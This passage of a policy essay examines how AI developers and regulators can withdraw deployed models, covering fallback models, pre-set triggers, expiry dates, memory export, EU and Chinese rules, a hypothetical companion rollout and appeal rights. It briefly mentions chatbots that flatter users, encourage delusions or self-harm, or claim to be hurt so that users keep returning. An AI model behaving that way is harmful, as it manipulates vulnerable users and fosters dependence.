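AI developers could also share the cost of withdrawing a model. Shipowners have long belonged to clubs that pool large losses, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for AI developers. Suppose ten companies each pay $20 million into a fund, and one of them later loses $150 million by withdrawing a model. If the fund covers two-thirds of the loss, the company bears only $50 million and has less reason to delay the withdrawal. But the fund would need to refuse claims from members that had skipped proper testing, or it would reward careless releases.

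Even without a fund, making withdrawal easier can also lead a company under competitive pressure to test less before release, because it expects to fix problems afterwards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should never depend on a single safeguard. Its example is a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. On one of them, three of the four safety mechanisms failed or came undone, and only the last prevented an explosion. The ability to withdraw a model is a similar last safeguard, and it can't replace testing because some harms are complete before anyone notices them.

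### Design measures

Different measures address different causes of difficulty, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Measure | Difficulty it reduces | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallback model | Work stops when the main model does | Real withdrawals, including the April 2025 rollback |
| Separate switches | One fault forces a company to remove everything | Google's pause of images of people |
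| Triggers fixed before launch | Managers postpone a costly decision | Long use in other industries; mostly a proposal for AI |
| Access that expires | A service continues unless someone acts | OpenAI's GPT-2 research contracts; otherwise a proposal |
| Notice and overlap | People have no time to adapt | Common practice, but few direct tests |
| Stable version names | Nobody can tell what has changed | Common practice for APIs |
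| Export of memories and settings | Users lose what they have built up | A proposal, with some support from other online services |
| Limits on design that invites attachment | Users grieve for the model | A proposal |

#### Fallbacks and switches

A fallback is only useful if customers have already tried it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a replacement that accepts less text than the original will fail on long prompts, however good its answers are. An older model may also share the fault that caused the withdrawal. During the Fable 5 suspension, most of the programmers in Hua's study switched to Opus 4.8 with no measurable loss of output, but they already knew that model.

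Keeping a fallback ready costs money every year but helps only in an emergency. Suppose it costs $1 million a year, and the developer has a 5% chance each year of having to withdraw its main model. If the withdrawal would cost $30 million without a fallback and $3 million with one, the fallback saves an average of $1.35 million a year, only slightly more than it costs. If customers would lose far more than the developer, the fallback is worth much more to society than to the developer paying for it.

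Separate switches let a developer remove one feature, or cut off one group of users, without affecting other users. Anthropic had no such switch for nationality in June 2026, so Americans also lost access to Fable 5 after an order about foreigners. But building one would have required Anthropic to check every customer's nationality, which many people would reasonably resent. Switches also make testing harder, because ten independent on-off switches allow 1,024 combinations and a fault may appear in only one of them.

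#### Triggers and expiry dates

A developer that fixes the trigger for withdrawal before launch commits itself while it still has little to lose. Without one fixed in advance, managers can always decide that the latest evidence isn't bad enough. Some failures also happen too fast for people to meet and decide what to do. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and nuclear power plants have automatic shutdown systems.

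The main drawback of a trigger that detects serious faults is false alarms. Suppose such a fault appears on one day in 1,000, and the trigger catches 95% of these faults but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. Only about 9% of its alarms will be real. A developer that shut down its model at every alarm would do so unnecessarily three or four times a year. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

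When access expires by default, the developer needs a reason to continue the service, as with a medicine whose approval expires. Expiry also discourages users from thinking of the model as theirs. However, few businesses will build anything important on a service that may disappear in six months. Their caution is sensible for an experimental feature but a serious drawback for a mature one.

#### Notice, overlap and version names

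Naito recommends a short overlap in which everyone can use both the old model and the new one, and a clear record of what has changed. Users could then compare the two and move their work gradually. The developer has to run both models during the overlap, and any harm the old one causes continues. Naito studied the removal of GPT-4o, which had no overlap, so the evidence shows why people might want one but not how well it would work.

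Stable version names help people see when a model has changed. Naito stopped collecting posts after 48 hours partly because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 and outsiders couldn't tell which version they were using. Wu points out that users can lose the service they value even if the model's name stays the same. With a fixed, dated version, a customer can check whether an update caused a problem and return to the earlier version if it did.

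But fixed versions can make the final withdrawal harder. A customer who never has to adapt may build more and more around one version, and the developer has to maintain every version that someone still uses. A sensible compromise is for the developer to set a retirement date for each version at release and extend it only for a stated reason.

#### Memories and attachment

An assistant that remembers a user's projects, preferences and past conversations becomes more useful and harder to leave over time. Wu cites Barbara Engels, who argued in 2016 that people who can't take their data to another service are easier to lock in and have less bargaining power. If users can export the assistant's memories and settings in a form other assistants can read, they lose less if it is withdrawn.

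Export may help people attached to a companion less, since some of Soulmate's users did not believe their companions could move to another service. An exported file can also contain private facts about the user's friends and relatives. If a provider withdrew a companion because it encouraged a user's delusions, moving its memories to another service might restart the problem.

The provider could instead try to prevent some of the attachment, for instance by stopping a chatbot from claiming to be hurt when a user leaves or from sending messages nobody asked for. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch. These changes may reduce one cause of attachment, though nobody has shown that they make a later removal less painful.

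Such limits also have a downside for users, because a lonely person may benefit from a warm chatbot. The provider also needs to know when attachment is becoming a problem. Naito suggests looking at general patterns, such as people who keep returning after a retirement notice, and at voluntary surveys instead of reading private conversations. But heavy use can mean that a product is helpful, so the provider should investigate these signals before deciding to remove anything.

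### What do the rules require?

The EU has the most detailed rules on withdrawing general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models can sign its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

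The Code requires a signatory to decide in advance how it will judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and to leave a safety margin. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must act before going any further. The options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary". The Code also lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, which can include holding back the weights at first.

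The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also comes close to requiring triggers. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must reassess the risks and update the report if one of those conditions occurs, and also before it releases a change that would undermine the explanation, such as giving the model new tools.

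This is weaker than an automatic trigger, because the signatory may conclude from its reassessment that the model can stay. The update is due only within "a reasonable amount of time". These duties concern large-scale dangers, which the AI Act calls systemic risks, so they would not normally cover a customer's broken software or the grief of someone who has lost an AI companion.

Some developers have made promises of their own. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to replace a deployed model with a less capable one if the model needed stronger safeguards and the company could not provide even adequate temporary ones. Staff and outsiders can cite such a promise when a withdrawal would be expensive. But a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic has done several times since, so the promise is less binding than a contract or a law.

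China has paid more attention to what happens to users. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. A provider that took such a feature offline would have to handle the ending properly, for example by giving advance notice or making a public statement. Advance notice is a modest duty, but it addresses a harm that the EU's Code largely leaves out. The draft would also bar providers from making emotional dependence a design goal and from obstructing users who want to leave a companion service.

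### A companion feature from launch to removal

Suppose a company wants to add a companion to its general-purpose assistant. The companion has a personality, remembers past conversations and sometimes starts new ones. The company worries that some people will come to depend on it, but laboratory tests can't show how many.

The company launches the companion on 1 January for 50,000 adult volunteers. They all know that their access ends on 31 August unless the company renews it, and that the company will announce its decision by 30 June. They can export their memories at any time. The companion runs as a named, fixed version, and the company can turn off its unprompted messages without shutting down the rest. The company also states publicly that it will stop accepting new users and investigate if more than 2% of users spend over three hours a day with the companion for a month.

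In April the figure reaches 2.6%, or 1,300 people. The company closes sign-ups and turns off unprompted messages for a randomly chosen half of the users. Heavy use falls only slightly in that half, so the messages are not the main cause. In a voluntary survey, many heavy users report seeing their friends less than before. Lonely people may have used the companion more, so the survey doesn't prove that the companion isolated anyone. But the company also can't show that the companion is safe for heavy users, and under the terms it set, it needs a good reason to continue.

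On 30 June the company announces that it won't renew access. For the next two months users can talk to both the companion and the ordinary assistant, which takes over any conversation about self-harm. The company explains its decision, offers the heaviest users help from trained staff, and switches the companion off on 31 August. If the company had found in April that the companion was encouraging people to hurt themselves, it would have switched the companion off that day and offered the explanation and support afterwards.

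Some of the 1,300 will still grieve, and others will lose something that was helping them. The precautions have limited the number of people affected and given them time. If the company had launched the companion to 10 million people and the same share had become heavy users, it would have had 260,000 heavy users. It would also have stood to lose much more revenue, and might have found reasons to keep the companion running.

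Even if the companion turns out to be harmless, the plan makes millions of people wait at least eight months for it, and a rival that skips these precautions may attract them first. The precautions would be excessive for a feature with little risk of dependence, such as a new way to format spreadsheets.

### Who controls the switch?

Making a capability easy to withdraw also makes it easier for a company or government to withdraw it for bad reasons. A provider with separate switches for groups of users could cut off a criminal network, but also a newspaper that had criticised it. An expiry date lets a company drop an unprofitable service without justifying the decision. A government that knows a provider can block one country or profession may be more tempted to order such a block.

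Users already object to providers' power to change or remove a service without explanation. In Wu's sample, 46% of the posts that made a demand called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, slightly more than the 42% that called for continued access to GPT-4o. People who protest with hashtags are not typical customers, but their complaint doesn't depend on how many of them there are, because this power affects anyone who relies on the service.

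The simplest safeguard is to require the government to give reasons for its decision. The US government's letter about Fable 5 reportedly gave none, which made the decision hard to challenge. If a full public explanation would be dangerous, for instance because it would teach attackers how to get past a model's safeguards, the government could give the details to an independent reviewer and publish a summary.

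Providers and users also have unequal rights to appeal. Springlex (2024), an unofficial copy of the AI Act, has a passage on the procedural rights of providers ordered to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. EU product law entitles these providers to the exact grounds for a decision, and normally to at least ten working days to respond before it takes effect. The AI Act passage gives no similar rights to the model's users. The EU's Digital Services Act is a possible precedent for such rights, since it generally requires a social network that suspends someone's account to state its reasons and provide a way to complain.

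An appeal should not delay an urgent withdrawal. A government could let the responsible authority suspend a model immediately, with the suspension lapsing after, say, 14 days unless an independent body confirms it. The authority would then have to make its case soon, but it wouldn't have to leave a dangerous model running in the meantime. A slow or poorly informed body might let a dangerous model return, but allowing one short extension when the evidence is incomplete could reduce that risk.

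Continuity rights would protect people when a provider withdraws a model for ordinary commercial reasons. Users could be entitled to a minimum notice period, their data, and a refund for any service they had paid for but not received. A stronger version would require the provider to leave a copy of the weights with an independent custodian, who could arrange for another company to run the model if the provider went bankrupt. Software companies sometimes make similar arrangements for their source code. Each extra copy of the weights is another that someone could steal, so custody would suit older models better than the most dangerous new ones.

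Publishing a model's weights would prevent justified withdrawals as well as arbitrary ones. For a model that might prove dangerous, a hosted service that gives users enforceable rights to notice, an explanation and an appeal is a better compromise. Those rights depend on courts or reviewers that can overrule both the provider and the government. People who live where no such body exists have good reason to prefer their own copy of the model.
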